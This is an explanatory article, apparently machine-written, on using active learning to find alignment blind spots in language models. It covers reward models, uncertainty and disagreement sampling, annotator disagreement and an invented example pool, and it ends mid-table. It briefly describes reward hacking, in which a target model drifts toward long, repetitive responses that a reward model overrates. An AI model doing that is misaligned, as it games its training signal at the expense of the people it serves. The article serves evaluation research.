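# Using active learning to find where a model's alignment fails

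## What active learning is and what counts as a blind spot

Active learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm chooses the examples that an annotator labels next. The usual alternative is to draw examples at random. Active learning makes sense when unlabeled examples are plentiful and labels are expensive, because annotators can label the few examples that help most. Most research on the method has aimed to train accurate classifiers, such as programs that distinguish photographs of dogs and cats.

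Developers of large language models have a related problem because they can collect millions of prompts but can pay people to check the model's responses to only a small fraction of them. The unchecked prompts may include whole classes of request on which the model behaves against its developers' intentions. Whether active learning can find those classes depends on what the failures look like and what the developers want the labels for.

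### How developers align a language model

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. The model learns to write fluently, but its responses may be unhelpful, misleading or unsafe. After pretraining, developers usually begin by training the model to imitate demonstrations, which are good responses written by people (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Demonstrations are slow to write, and for qualities such as tone or harmlessness there is often no single correct response.

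Comparing is easier. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, which yields a preference pair. From many such pairs a second model, the reward model, learns to give any response a numerical score. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, ties the scores to the annotator's choices:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

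Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the two responses, and $r$ is the score. If the scores are equal, the annotator is equally likely to pick either response. A response that scores 1 point higher has a 73% chance of being picked, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model toward high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version trained on demonstrations.

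Direct preference optimization is a variant that trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In mathematics or programming, an automatic checker can supply the reward. But most of what developers mean by good behavior has no automatic checker, so someone or something has to judge it. Below, "alignment data" means all such judgments, whether used to train a model or to test it, in the form of demonstrations, preference pairs, and labels that mark a response as safe or unsafe. The "target model" is the model whose behavior is being tested or corrected.

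### Why careful labels stay scarce

*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) timed 21 evaluators on 100 items each in two datasets. A judgment alone took just under a minute, while a judgment with the evaluator's reasoning took about six minutes. Expert judgments are much more expensive. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise preferences on legal work, at an estimated value of $48,500, or roughly $16 a judgment.

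An AI judge, meaning a language model instructed to grade text, is far cheaper than human labelers, and its labels can be the better purchase for bulk training data. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI labels for hostility toward immigrants in German TikTok comments. Crowdworkers cost 8.3 cents a label and GPT-5.2 about a tenth of a cent. For three of four base models, small classifiers trained on 24,774 AI labels beat those trained on 3,800 human labels, and the AI labels cost about a tenth as much in total.

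AI labels do not remove the need for careful human labels. Hakimi and colleagues could make their comparison only because people had labeled the test set, which also exposed a pattern in the AI's mistakes. On comments about border control, every version of the AI annotator reported hostility more often than people did, by 45 to 63 percentage points. This had a negligible effect on overall accuracy, so anyone who looked only at the overall score would have missed it.

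Judges also differ from one another. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) tested six widely used models on about 350 safety prompts and found contrasting verdicts on the same input. In *BMMS* (2026), a study of whether models obey their developers' written policies, GPT-4o broke a hard rule in 9, 14 or 17 of 40 test cases, depending on which of three AI judges graded them.

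*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) tested whether a language model could identify its own doubtful cases, using 500 three-sided dice, some of them loaded. The model read a description of each die, predicted how the rolls would fall, and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. Its confidence averaged 91 when the description gave no information and its predictions were poor, but only 15 when the description nearly gave the answer away and its predictions were almost perfect. The test covered one model with one prompt design on an artificial task, but it is evidence against asking a judge which cases to send to an expert. Developers still need another way to allocate their label budget, the number of judgments they can pay for.

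### The active learning loop

The MIT lecture *Growing or Compressing Datasets* sets out the standard procedure for active learning. It starts with a collection of unlabeled inputs, called the pool, and a model already trained on a few labeled ones.

1. The model makes a prediction for each input in the pool.
2. A selection rule gives each input a score for how useful its label would be. (The technical literature calls this an acquisition function.)
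3. Annotators label the top-scoring inputs, which then leave the pool.
4. The developers retrain the model on all the labels so far and go back to step 1, until the label budget runs out or the model is good enough.

The TikTok study included such a loop. Hakimi and colleagues started with 30 labeled comments, added 50 in each of ten rounds, and retrained the classifier from scratch each time, for a total of 530 labels.

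A toy example in the MIT lecture shows why active learning can beat random selection. The inputs are points on a line, with one class to the left of an unknown boundary and the other to the right. Labeling a point in the middle of the stretch where the boundary could lie rules out half of that stretch. Repeating this step gets close to the boundary in about 6 rounds, while random selection takes close to 100. In theory, the error after $n$ labels shrinks like $2^{-n}$, compared with $1/n$ for random selection.

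That speed depends on the assumption that there is only one boundary and that every point on either side of it belongs to the expected class. The procedure will never find a small cluster of exceptions deep inside the left-hand region, because each answer moves the next query closer to the boundary. How well active learning works on a language model therefore depends a good deal on how many of the model's failures are in isolated clusters like this.

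Language models also change the loop. A label is now usually a judgment of the target model's response to a prompt, and retraining a large target model after every batch would take too much compute. Step 4 can instead update the reward model or a surrogate, which is a model that takes little compute and predicts which inputs the target model will fail on. The pool doesn't have to stay fixed either. *From Selection to Generation* (2025), a survey of the field, describes methods in which a language model writes new inputs on demand. The selection rule is still central, and it can favor inputs on which one model is uncertain, inputs on which several models disagree, regions that earlier labels have not covered, or inputs on which a surrogate predicts failure.

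### Four kinds of blind spot

A blind spot is a set of inputs on which the target model misbehaves and which its developers' current data and tests do not reveal. The term depends on what the developers know, so a weakness they have already documented is no longer a blind spot, even if it is serious.

Some blind spots lie near a decision boundary. For example, a model should answer some requests about medication doses and treat others with caution. Near the line between the two, the model's probabilities are close to even, and it will get some cases wrong. Anyone who can read those probabilities has a warning that the model may fail there.

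Other blind spots lie in rarely sampled topics. A model may fail on half of all requests in a minor language or about an unusual trade, and the developers may never see it because a typical test set contains one such request or none. This can happen whether or not the model is uncertain on these inputs.

Confident failures are harder to find. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a classifier trained only on photographs of black dogs and white or brown cats. Color perfectly separates the two classes, so the classifier may learn only color, in which case it will label a white dog as a cat with high confidence. The paper calls such errors unknown unknowns and states that active learning cannot find them. That is right when examples are selected by the model's own uncertainty, but too strong for choosing examples to label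 in general, because the paper's own remedy is an algorithm that decides, within a fixed budget, which confident predictions a person should check.

Earlier work often counted a prediction as confident if its score passed a cutoff, typically 0.65 for a choice between two classes. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) argues that this ignores the error rate a confidence score already implies. Among 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.9, about 10 should be wrong, so finding those 10 reveals nothing new about the model, while finding 40 would show that it is overconfident. On this view, the search should target regions where the model is wrong more often than its confidence implies.

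The last kind appears only in some repeated runs of the same prompt. Language models normally pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal in one run and a harmful answer in another. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran 876 harmful prompts through four small models under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature (the setting that controls how random the token choices are). An AI judge graded the responses, and its verdict changed at least once for 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model. Some of that variation is noise in the judge's grading, but most of it seems to reflect real differences in the responses. If a prompt fails in 5% of runs, a tester needs about 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure.

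The categories overlap. Larsen found unstable verdicts on 89% of 112 prompts about copyrighted material and on none of 15 prompts about self-harm, which suggests that intermittent failures are often boundary failures too. All four models had between 7 and 12 billion parameters, so the percentages may not hold for much larger ones.

### Whose fault is it?

When an annotator marks a response as bad, the target model is only the first suspect.

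If experts agree the response is bad and the reward model also scores it low, the supervision was right but the target model has not learned from it. More training on similar prompts is a sensible fix.

If the reward model gives the same response a high score, the target model has learned what its training rewarded. Further training against that reward model will entrench the behavior, so the labels should first go toward correcting the reward model. Liu and colleagues explain that this can happen even when a reward model predicts annotators' choices well on average, because optimization pushes the target model toward the highest-scoring responses, which tend to be ones the reward model overrates. Researchers call this reward hacking, and one symptom is long, repetitive text that scores well but that people dislike.

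Safety classifiers, which mark prompts or responses as permitted or forbidden, also have faults. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reworded safety policies while keeping their meaning the same or nearly so, and counted how often AI judges changed their verdicts. Across four judges, 53% to 72% of the changes were excusable because the case was ambiguous or the rewording was not quite equivalent. Another 18% to 43% occurred in clear cases with equivalent wordings. The higher figures are largely due to one manipulation, moving an exception clause to the front of the policy, which may change what a reader takes to be the main obligation.

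The written rules can also be at fault. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that set two reasonable principles against each other. In one, a user wants a paragraph telling a board that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs, with no caveats, so following instructions conflicts with giving sound business advice. Three AI judges that read OpenAI's published rules agreed only moderately on whether responses complied (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Zhang and colleagues argue that when five OpenAI models respond in very different ways and all fail the compliance check, the rules themselves are probably at fault. This argument depends on the responses being different, because if the models all failed in the same way,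 a shared mistake would explain the failures just as well.

Even a clear rule can lose part of its meaning before it reaches the judge. *BMMS* reports a rule that kept its prohibition but lost a clause exempting cases where compliance would enable a worse harm. The judge could then mark a model as breaking the rule when it had followed the full version.

The distinction matters for the labeling budget because more labels cannot fix an ambiguous rule. Lail separates a judge's uncertainty about what experts would say, which more labels reduce, from real disagreement among the experts, which they do not. If a selection method keeps sending ambiguous cases to annotators, they will keep splitting in the same way. It is useful to learn that a rule is ambiguous, but a handful of labels will show this, and then somebody has to rewrite the rule.

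### An invented example

The following numbers are invented, and later sections reuse them. A pool holds 100,000 prompts, and the target model fails on 1,000 (1%) of them. For simplicity, the model either always fails on a given prompt or never does, and every label is correct. The failures fall into three groups.

| Group | Failures | Where they lie | Expected number in 500 random labels | Chance that 500 random labels miss the whole group |
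|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | Among the 5,000 prompts on which the model is least certain | 4.5 | 0.01 |
| B | 50 | In one rare topic of 100 prompts, out of 200 topics | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| C | 50 | Scattered; the model is confident, and all comparable models fail too | 0.25 | 0.78 |

No prompt from group B or C is among the 5,000 least certain. A random sample of 500 contains about 5 failures, nearly all from group A. Each random draw misses group C with probability 0.9995, so all 500 draws miss it with probability $0.9995^{500} \approx 0.78$.

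The proportions favor uncertainty sampling, since 90% of the failures occur where the model is least certain. It would do much worse on a pool with more failures like those in group C.

### Finding failures, estimating their rate, training a better model

Suppose the developers use their 500 labels on prompts drawn from the 5,000 least certain ones. They find about 90 failures, instead of the 5 they would find by random selection. The lift, meaning the failure rate among selected inputs divided by the rate under random selection, is 18, so the method works well as a search for failures.

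The deliberately chosen sample badly overestimates the failure rate, because the model fails on 18% of the sample but only 1% of the pool. This gap between a deliberately chosen sample and its population is sampling bias. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) point out in *Active Testing* that labeling the least certain inputs tends to overstate a model's error, because those inputs are harder than average, and that the bias does far more damage in testing than in training. Statistical weights can correct it under certain conditions, which the section on sampling bias covers. The random sample needs no correction, but it is imprecise. About 96 times in 100, it will contain between 1 and 9 failures, giving an estimate between 0.2% and 1.8%.

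Finding failures does not by itself show how often they occur. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) makes this point about ordinary software, where a counterexample proves that a program can fail but not whether it fails too often to meet a reliability requirement. Random testing can settle that, but it can take many runs. A tester needs about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one instance of a failure that affects one input in 10,000.

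*Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2012) formally distinguishes searching from surveying. In a search, the value of a set of labels is the number of targets it contains. In a survey, the value rises as the remaining variance in the estimated number of targets falls. Most active learning instead tries to improve a model's accuracy.

Suppose only one more prompt can be labeled, and there are three candidates. The first has a predicted failure probability of 0.95, and a searcher should choose it. The second has a probability of 0.5. Uncertainty sampling, a common rule for choosing training examples, would select it because its outcome is the least certain. The third has a probability of only 0.1, but it closely resembles 3,000 other prompts that will probably behave the same way. A surveyor should choose it because its label gives the most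 information about the total number of failures.

With more than one label left, even a searcher should sometimes pass over the most likely failure. Garnett and colleagues give an example with two labels and three points. Two of the points are linked, with a 0.3 probability that both are targets and a 0.7 probability that neither is. The third is independent and has a 0.4 probability of being a target. Labeling the third point first finds 0.7 targets on average, while starting with one of the pair finds 0.88, because a hit there guarantees a second. They also prove that, for some arrangements of targets, looking further ahead can beat looking less far ahead by an arbitrarily large factor.

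*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) builds this separation into a testing tool for generative models. The tool uses one surrogate for both purposes but a different selection rule for each. To estimate average performance, it picks the input whose label would most reduce the variance of the estimate. Under the surrogate's assumptions, that choice does not depend on earlier verdicts, so a tester could list all the inputs in advance. To find failures, it favors inputs with a high predicted chance of failure or high uncertainty, and each new verdict can change which input it picks next.

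Training needs different labels from a search or a survey. The 90 failures from the uncertain prompts would give the developers plenty of examples for correcting group A but none for groups B and C. Garnett and colleagues note that labels can work very well for a search or a survey and still leave a model that is wrong over large parts of its domain.

A plain count of failures is probably the wrong score when searching for blind spots. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (Parashar, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that, in tests of robots and self-driving software, choosing scenarios by uncertainty alone may pick harmless ones, while choosing by predicted failure alone may produce duplicates. In the invented pool, a plain count ranks 90 failures from group A far above a sample with five from A and one each from B and C. The smaller sample reveals more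 blind spots because it includes failures from all three groups.

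## Uncertainty sampling: labeling what the model is unsure about

Uncertainty sampling uses the label budget on the inputs where a single model's prediction is least certain. It is simple and popular because it needs only that model and a way to measure its uncertainty. How well it works on a real model depends on how closely uncertainty tracks misbehavior and whether a label can resolve the uncertainty.

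### Least confidence, margin and entropy

Suppose a tester knows how likely the target model is to refuse a prompt and how likely it is to comply. Three common formulas turn those probabilities into a score. Least confidence is one minus the probability of the likeliest outcome. The margin is the difference between the two highest probabilities, so a small margin means high uncertainty. Entropy uses the probabilities of all the outcomes:

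$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

With two outcomes, entropy runs from 0 bits (certainty) to 1 bit (an even split). The table compares two harmful requests. The model refuses one with probability 0.55 and complies with the other with probability 0.99.

| Score | Refuses with probability 0.55 | Complies harmfully with probability 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Least confidence | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Margin | 0.10 | 0.98 |
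| Entropy | 0.99 bits | 0.08 bits |

Under all three scores, the annotator labels the prompt that the model usually refuses, and the prompt that almost always gets a harmful answer ranks near the bottom of the list.

With two outcomes, the three scores always rank inputs in the same order, but with more outcomes the rankings can differ. Suppose the model can also ask a clarifying question, which adds a third outcome. An input with probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 has a smaller margin than one with 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 (0.01 against 0.10), but it also has lower entropy (1.07 bits against 1.57). Margin sampling would pick the first input because its top two outcomes are almost equally likely, while entropy sampling would pick the second because its probabilities are spread more evenly.

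Rare failures get low uncertainty scores too. A model that complies with a harmful request once in 1,000 runs has an entropy of about 0.01 bits on that request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) shows that such cases are common. Four of five safety-trained models gave harmful answers to fewer than 1.6% of harmful queries when only the most likely response to each query was counted. That share rose steadily with more samples for every model. One Llama model looked safer than a Qwen model at first, but less safe after 1,000 samples per query.

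In Larsen's tests of refusals, 14.3% of the harmful prompts fell below the study's threshold for stable behavior. A score based on a few runs per prompt would therefore flag only a minority of prompts, and it could not distinguish prompts that rarely fail from those that never fail.

### Measuring uncertainty in a language model

A language model outputs probabilities for the next token rather than directly giving a probability of refusing, so a tester has to build a measure of uncertainty from those probabilities, from repeated responses, or from the model's statements about its own confidence. Researchers often grade such measures by their AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect measure gives 1.

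The uncertainty measure that takes the least compute is token entropy, which is the entropy of the next-token probabilities averaged over one response. *Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports supporting evidence from 1,000 jailbreak attempts, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. In all four models tested, harmful responses had higher average entropy than safe refusals (1.16 versus 0.48 for Llama-3.1-8B). The difference ranged from 0.58 to 1.02 standard deviations across the models, which would mean an AUC of roughly 0.66 to 0.76 if both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width.

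That comparison probably makes token entropy look more useful than it is. Refusals are formulaic, and Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to models having learned a small set of refusal templates. A harmless short story would also have high entropy, because there are many ways to write one. Most prompts in a realistic pool are ordinary requests, so a tester who sorted by token entropy could label a lot of harmless creative writing.

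*LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) points out that token entropy cannot distinguish a change of phrasing from a change of meaning. Semantic entropy addresses this problem. The tester samples several responses to the same prompt, uses a second model to group responses that imply each other, and computes the entropy over the groups. If eight of ten responses recommend two tablets and the other two recommend four, the semantic entropy is 0.72 bits, however the responses are worded.

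Estimating semantic entropy takes a lot of computation. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), it typically requires about 10 full responses per input, and the number of comparisons between them can grow with the square of that number. For the invented pool, a tester would have to generate a million responses before labeling any inputs. Probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, can predict semantic entropy from one pass and avoid most of that computation.

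Even when computed in full, semantic entropy can be a weak signal. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and got an AUC of 0.58. The models had learned the misconceptions and repeated them confidently. Probes for correctness reached 0.77 to 0.92 on the same task.

Alignment training can make this worse. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions from an aligned model. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers had the same meaning, and a looser way of grouping answers raised that to 79%. When all ten answers have the same meaning, semantic entropy is zero whether they are right or wrong, so its AUC on those questions must be 0.5. Token entropy had a slightly better AUC of 0.60 on those questions. Its AUC was 0.72 on grade-school math problems but only 0.52 on TruthfulQA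 as a whole.

In a separate comparison, Liu found that alignment training raised the share of single-meaning questions from 1.0% to 28.5% for Qwen3-14B. The share was only 5.5% and 1.0% for aligned models from two other families, so the loss of signal depends heavily on the model and its training.

Most of these tests concern factual errors, but *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied safety in models that read both images and text. In one example, a photograph shows bleach and an acidic toilet cleaner, and the user asks for instructions for cleaning a bathroom with both. Mixing them releases chlorine gas. Entropy can be low when a model adopts the unsafe plan, and high when it is choosing between two equally safe phrasings. Entropy separated safe from unsafe reasoning steps with an AUC of only 0.61, while a small classifier trained to predict danger reached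 0.89.

The classifier had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of data it was tested on. The labels were also rough, since every step on a path that ended badly counted as unsafe, and this probably lowered both figures. Still, an AUC of 0.61 is poor for a measure meant to direct a search.

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about deciding when a model should decline to answer. They found that entropy was unreliable for some models, and that adding a probe for correctness generally helped across three question-answering benchmarks and four model families.

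A tester can also ask the model how confident it is. In Lail's dice experiment, stated confidence was highest where the predictions were poor, so relying on it without training the model for it is risky. Even accurate confidence may not show whether a model is aligned. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) distinguishes calibration, which is whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right, from alignment, which is whether its behavior follows human goals. For example, a model that writes malware for a user can be highly confident, and correct, that the code will run.

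### Why near ties are informative

For preference pairs, the obvious measure of uncertainty is the gap between the reward model's scores for the two responses. Here there is a mathematical argument for labeling the least certain cases. Let $\Delta$ be the true reward gap, let $p = \sigma(\Delta)$ be the probability that an annotator picks the first response, and let $y$ be 1 if the annotator does so and 0 otherwise. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-likelihood of one label and its derivative are

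$$\ell(\Delta) = y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p), \qquad \frac{d\ell}{d\Delta} = y - p.$$

The expected square of that derivative is the Fisher information, a standard measure of how much one observation reveals about an unknown quantity:

$$I(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[(y-p)^2\big] = p(1-p).$$

The information a label gives about the gap between two responses' scores is 0.25 at a gap of 0, 0.105 at a gap of 2 and 0.018 at a gap of 4. At a gap of 4, annotators pick the better response 98% of the time, so a label is rarely surprising. About 14 such labels give as much information about the gap as one label at a gap of 0.

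Near ties are not always worth labeling. A reward model learns from the features that distinguish the two responses, so a label teaches it almost nothing when those features barely differ. For example, two nearly identical refusals are a near tie, but paying to label them wastes money.

Near ties also take many labels to settle, even though each label is informative. Suppose a tester looks at one pair in isolation and wants the estimated gap to be two standard errors from zero. That takes about 10 labels if the true gap is 2, but about 1,600 if it is 0.1, and those 1,600 labels only show which of two almost equally good responses is slightly better.

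### Choosing pairs by remaining uncertainty

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, combine the size of the estimated gap with how well the reward model knows it. Their aim is to train a reward model that ranks every pair correctly with few labels. For each pair they compute a confidence interval around the estimated gap and score the pair by

$$\text{remaining uncertainty} = \text{half-width of the interval} - |\text{estimated gap}|.$$

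The score is positive only if the interval contains zero, meaning it is still unclear which response is better. Suppose one pair has an estimated gap of 3 and a half-width of 2. Its interval runs from 1 to 5, so the order is settled and the score is −1. A second pair has a gap of 0.2 and a half-width of 0.5, for a score of 0.3. A third has a gap of 0.1 and a half-width of 0.05, for a score of −0.05. The new rule picks the second pair, while choosing the widest interval would waste a label on the first and plain uncertainty sampling would waste one on the third.

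Zhao and Jun illustrate the saving with $d$ unrelated pairs, where one pair has a small gap $\epsilon$ and the rest have a gap of 1. Always labeling the pair with the widest interval takes on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels, because it keeps labeling pairs whose order is already clear. Their rule takes on the order of $d + 1/\epsilon^2$ labels. With 100 pairs and a smallest gap of 0.1, the two methods take 10,000 and 200 labels respectively, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

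They prove a more general guarantee for a second algorithm, which works in rounds and plans how to divide each round's labels among the pairs. With high probability it ranks every pair correctly, and the main term in its label cost is proportional, up to logarithmic factors, to

$$\rho^* = \min_{\lambda}\max_{z} \frac{\lVert z\rVert^2_{H(\lambda,\theta^*)^{-1}}}{(z^\top\theta^*)^2}.$$

Here $z$ is the difference in features between two responses, $\theta^*$ is the vector of true weights on those features, and $z^\top\theta^*$ is the true reward gap. The allocation $\lambda$ gives each pair's share of the labels, and $H$ is the information this allocation yields. The numerator is therefore a variance, and the number of labels needed depends on the pair whose variance is largest relative to its squared gap.

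A lower bound shows that this main term is the best possible up to logarithmic factors and a constant that grows with the largest gap. The proofs assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and that no pair is exactly tied.

Zhao and Jun tested the simpler rule on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. They kept a small language model fixed, trained only a linear reward model on top of it, and requested labels in batches of 50. Averaged over 50 runs, their rule gave higher accuracy on held-out pairs than five alternatives, including random selection. Plain uncertainty sampling was less accurate at first but later came close.

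The resulting reward models were also better at picking the best of eight responses, as scored by two larger reward models, although some confidence intervals included zero improvement. In a synthetic test of the second algorithm, plain uncertainty sampling did much worse than every other method. It kept labeling 40 near ties that all depended on the same feature direction, and learned little about the other 60 pairs. The test was designed to cause this failure, but a real pool with many similar borderline prompts could cause it too.

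### Ignorance and ambiguity

A predicted probability near 0.5 can reflect gaps in what the model has learned (epistemic uncertainty) or real disagreement among people (aleatoric uncertainty). More labels reduce only the epistemic uncertainty.

Entropy mixes the two, and it can also be low when the model lacks the knowledge to answer. *Semantic Energy* (2025) describes a model that gives the same wrong answer in all five samples, so its semantic entropy is zero.

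Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, built a system that acts only on ignorance. A fast reward model compares two responses, and if it is too uncertain, the system sends the pair to DeepSeek-R1, a slower but more accurate AI judge. They trained the reward model on 6,766 preference pairs. For each new pair it produces a preference score, which reflects how evenly annotators would split, and a separate uncertainty value:

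$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi^\top \Sigma\,\phi}$$

The vector $\phi$ describes the pair, $\Sigma$ is small in directions the training data covered well, and $\lambda$ is a scaling constant. Unfamiliar pairs therefore get a high $u$. A pair on which annotators would split evenly gets a low $u$ if the training data contained many similar pairs, so the reward model still judges it.

The table compares this with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge. Accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which the system chose the response that the benchmark marks as better.

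| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Reward model alone | Random routing | Uncertainty routing | Judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 87.3 | 89.1 | 91.6 | 92.3 |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 68.0 | 77.1 | 81.9 | 88.1 |

The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, so comparing methods by number of calls understates the time uncertainty sampling takes. Even so, it was more accurate than random selection when both took about the same time. On RewardBench, sending the judge 24.1% of pairs, chosen by uncertainty, took 540 seconds and gave 90.6% accuracy, while sending 42.5%, chosen at random, took 541 seconds and gave 89.1%.

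The results for safety are less encouraging. In RewardBench's safety category, uncertainty routing raised accuracy from 89.4% to only 90.0%, while random routing reached 91.6%. In RM-Bench's safety category, uncertainty routing did better than random routing, with 92.7% against 91.6%. One possible reason for the weaker results is that $u$ measures distance from the training data, so it doesn't detect when the reward model has learned the wrong lesson from familiar examples.

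Xu and colleagues also used the system to train a language model. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, the trained model's win rate was 28.1% without the judge, 28.5% with random routing of about 18% of comparisons, and 29.8% with uncertainty routing of a similar share. This modest gain does not show that the router finds the target model's failures, because a reward model can be unsure how to rank two good responses.

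### Items that nobody can settle

Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) write in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* that standard active learning often assumes each item has one true label, the annotator supplies it without error, and every label costs the same. They divide the variation among annotators into mistakes, which relabeling can correct, and plausible differences of opinion.

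Annotators of alignment data often disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. Annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. Taste, response length, vague prompts and similar factors contributed to more than 75% of the disagreements. Annotators also frequently disagreed about refusals. For example, when one response rejected the premise of a question about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet and the other answered the question, annotators disagreed about which was better.

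The same study found that standard reward models gave about as large a margin on disputed pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed, so a large margin is poor evidence of consensus. Training on the majority vote, which is the usual practice, contributes to this because it gives a 3–1 split and a unanimous vote the same label.

In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained models to state a confidence that matches the split among annotators. They used datasets on sarcasm, sentiment and offensive language in which, on average, 75% to 83% of annotators sided with the majority. The training made stated confidence follow human disagreement more closely without hurting accuracy.

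Uncertainty that reflects human disagreement is useful for warning users that a judgment is contested. But the better a model's uncertainty reflects that disagreement, the more reliably uncertainty sampling will select items on which people disagree. A developer who wants labels that settle a question should instead use this kind of uncertainty to screen those items out.

An earlier study shows how much of a labeling budget can be wasted this way. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested whether eight active learning methods could train accurate models with fewer labels, using five models and four datasets of questions about images. The methods generally did no better than random selection, and sometimes did worse. Early on, they picked many examples that the models of the time could not learn. Such examples made up about 25% to 30% of the pool. Some were ambiguous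 questions, such as "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several objects. Others required reading text in the image or knowing what a symbol meant.

When Karamcheti and colleagues removed half of the pool, mostly examples of this kind, active learning became two to three times as label-efficient as random selection. The gain was smaller when they removed a quarter or a tenth. Developers could not copy this step directly, because identifying the examples required labels for the whole pool.

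Whether such examples are worth labeling depends on the aim. A question about a word painted on a wall has a clear answer, and a cluster of such questions that a model always gets wrong is a blind spot. Labeling the cluster for training is wasteful if the model cannot learn from it, but a search for failures should find it. The ambiguous shelf question is a poor use of labels for either purpose.

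One way to tell the difference is to have several people label each selected item. If opinion is evenly split, five annotators will all agree only about 6% of the time, so five labels are usually enough to reveal ambiguity. But at five labels per item, 500 labels cover only 100 items.

### The invented pool again

In the invented pool, labeling 500 of the 5,000 least certain prompts finds about 90 failures, all from group A. Labeling all 5,000 would find all 900 failures in group A but none from B or C. The remaining 95,000 prompts would contain 100 failures, about one in every 950. If the developers chose 100 of the original 500 prompts at random instead, they would find about 17 fewer failures on average and have only about a 10% chance of finding one from group B or C.

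Finding 90 failures also depends on a generous assumption. Placing 900 of 1,000 failures among the 5% least certain prompts implies an AUC of about 0.93, much higher than the entropy measures achieved in the studies above. If the uncertainty scores of failures and successes instead follow bell curves of equal width, the same 500 labels would find about 11 failures with an AUC of 0.61, which Cai and colleagues found for entropy. They would find about 21 with an AUC of 0.72, Liu's figure for math problems. Random selection finds 5, so even a weak measure of uncertainty can be worth using if it takes little compute, but the lift would be between 2 and 4 instead of 18.

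## Disagreement sampling: labeling where models differ

Disagreement sampling compares the predictions of several models and labels the inputs on which they differ most. It is meant to separate gaps in what a model has learned from real disagreement among people. If models fit the existing labels equally well but make different predictions for a new input, the existing labels are not enough to determine the answer, and a new label will be evidence against some of the models.

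### How a committee chooses what to label

Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky introduced this approach in 1992 as query by committee. In the toy problem of points on a line, each member of the committee uses a different boundary that fits the labels so far. The members disagree only where the true boundary could still lie, so the method selects points there for labeling. They all give the same wrong label to a cluster of exceptions deep inside the left-hand region, so the method never selects it.

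Developers can form a committee by training the same kind of model several times with different random starting weights or different subsets of the labels. Researchers call the result an ensemble. A committee can also combine models from different companies.

There are several ways to score how much the members differ. Vote entropy is the entropy of the shares of votes that the options receive. Variance measures how far apart the members' predicted probabilities are. BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), which Houlsby and colleagues proposed in 2011, takes the uncertainty of the committee as a whole and subtracts the average uncertainty of its members:

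$$\text{BALD} = H\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\Big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k)$$

Here $K$ is the number of members, $p_k$ is the probability that member $k$ gives, and $H$ is entropy. The result is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member, which is the number of bits a label should reveal about which member to believe. The table shows this value for three committees that predict whether annotators will call a response harmful.

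| Members' probabilities of "harmful" | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five members, all at 0.5 | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits | 0 bits |
| Six members, three at 0.05 and three at 0.95 | 1.00 bits | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |
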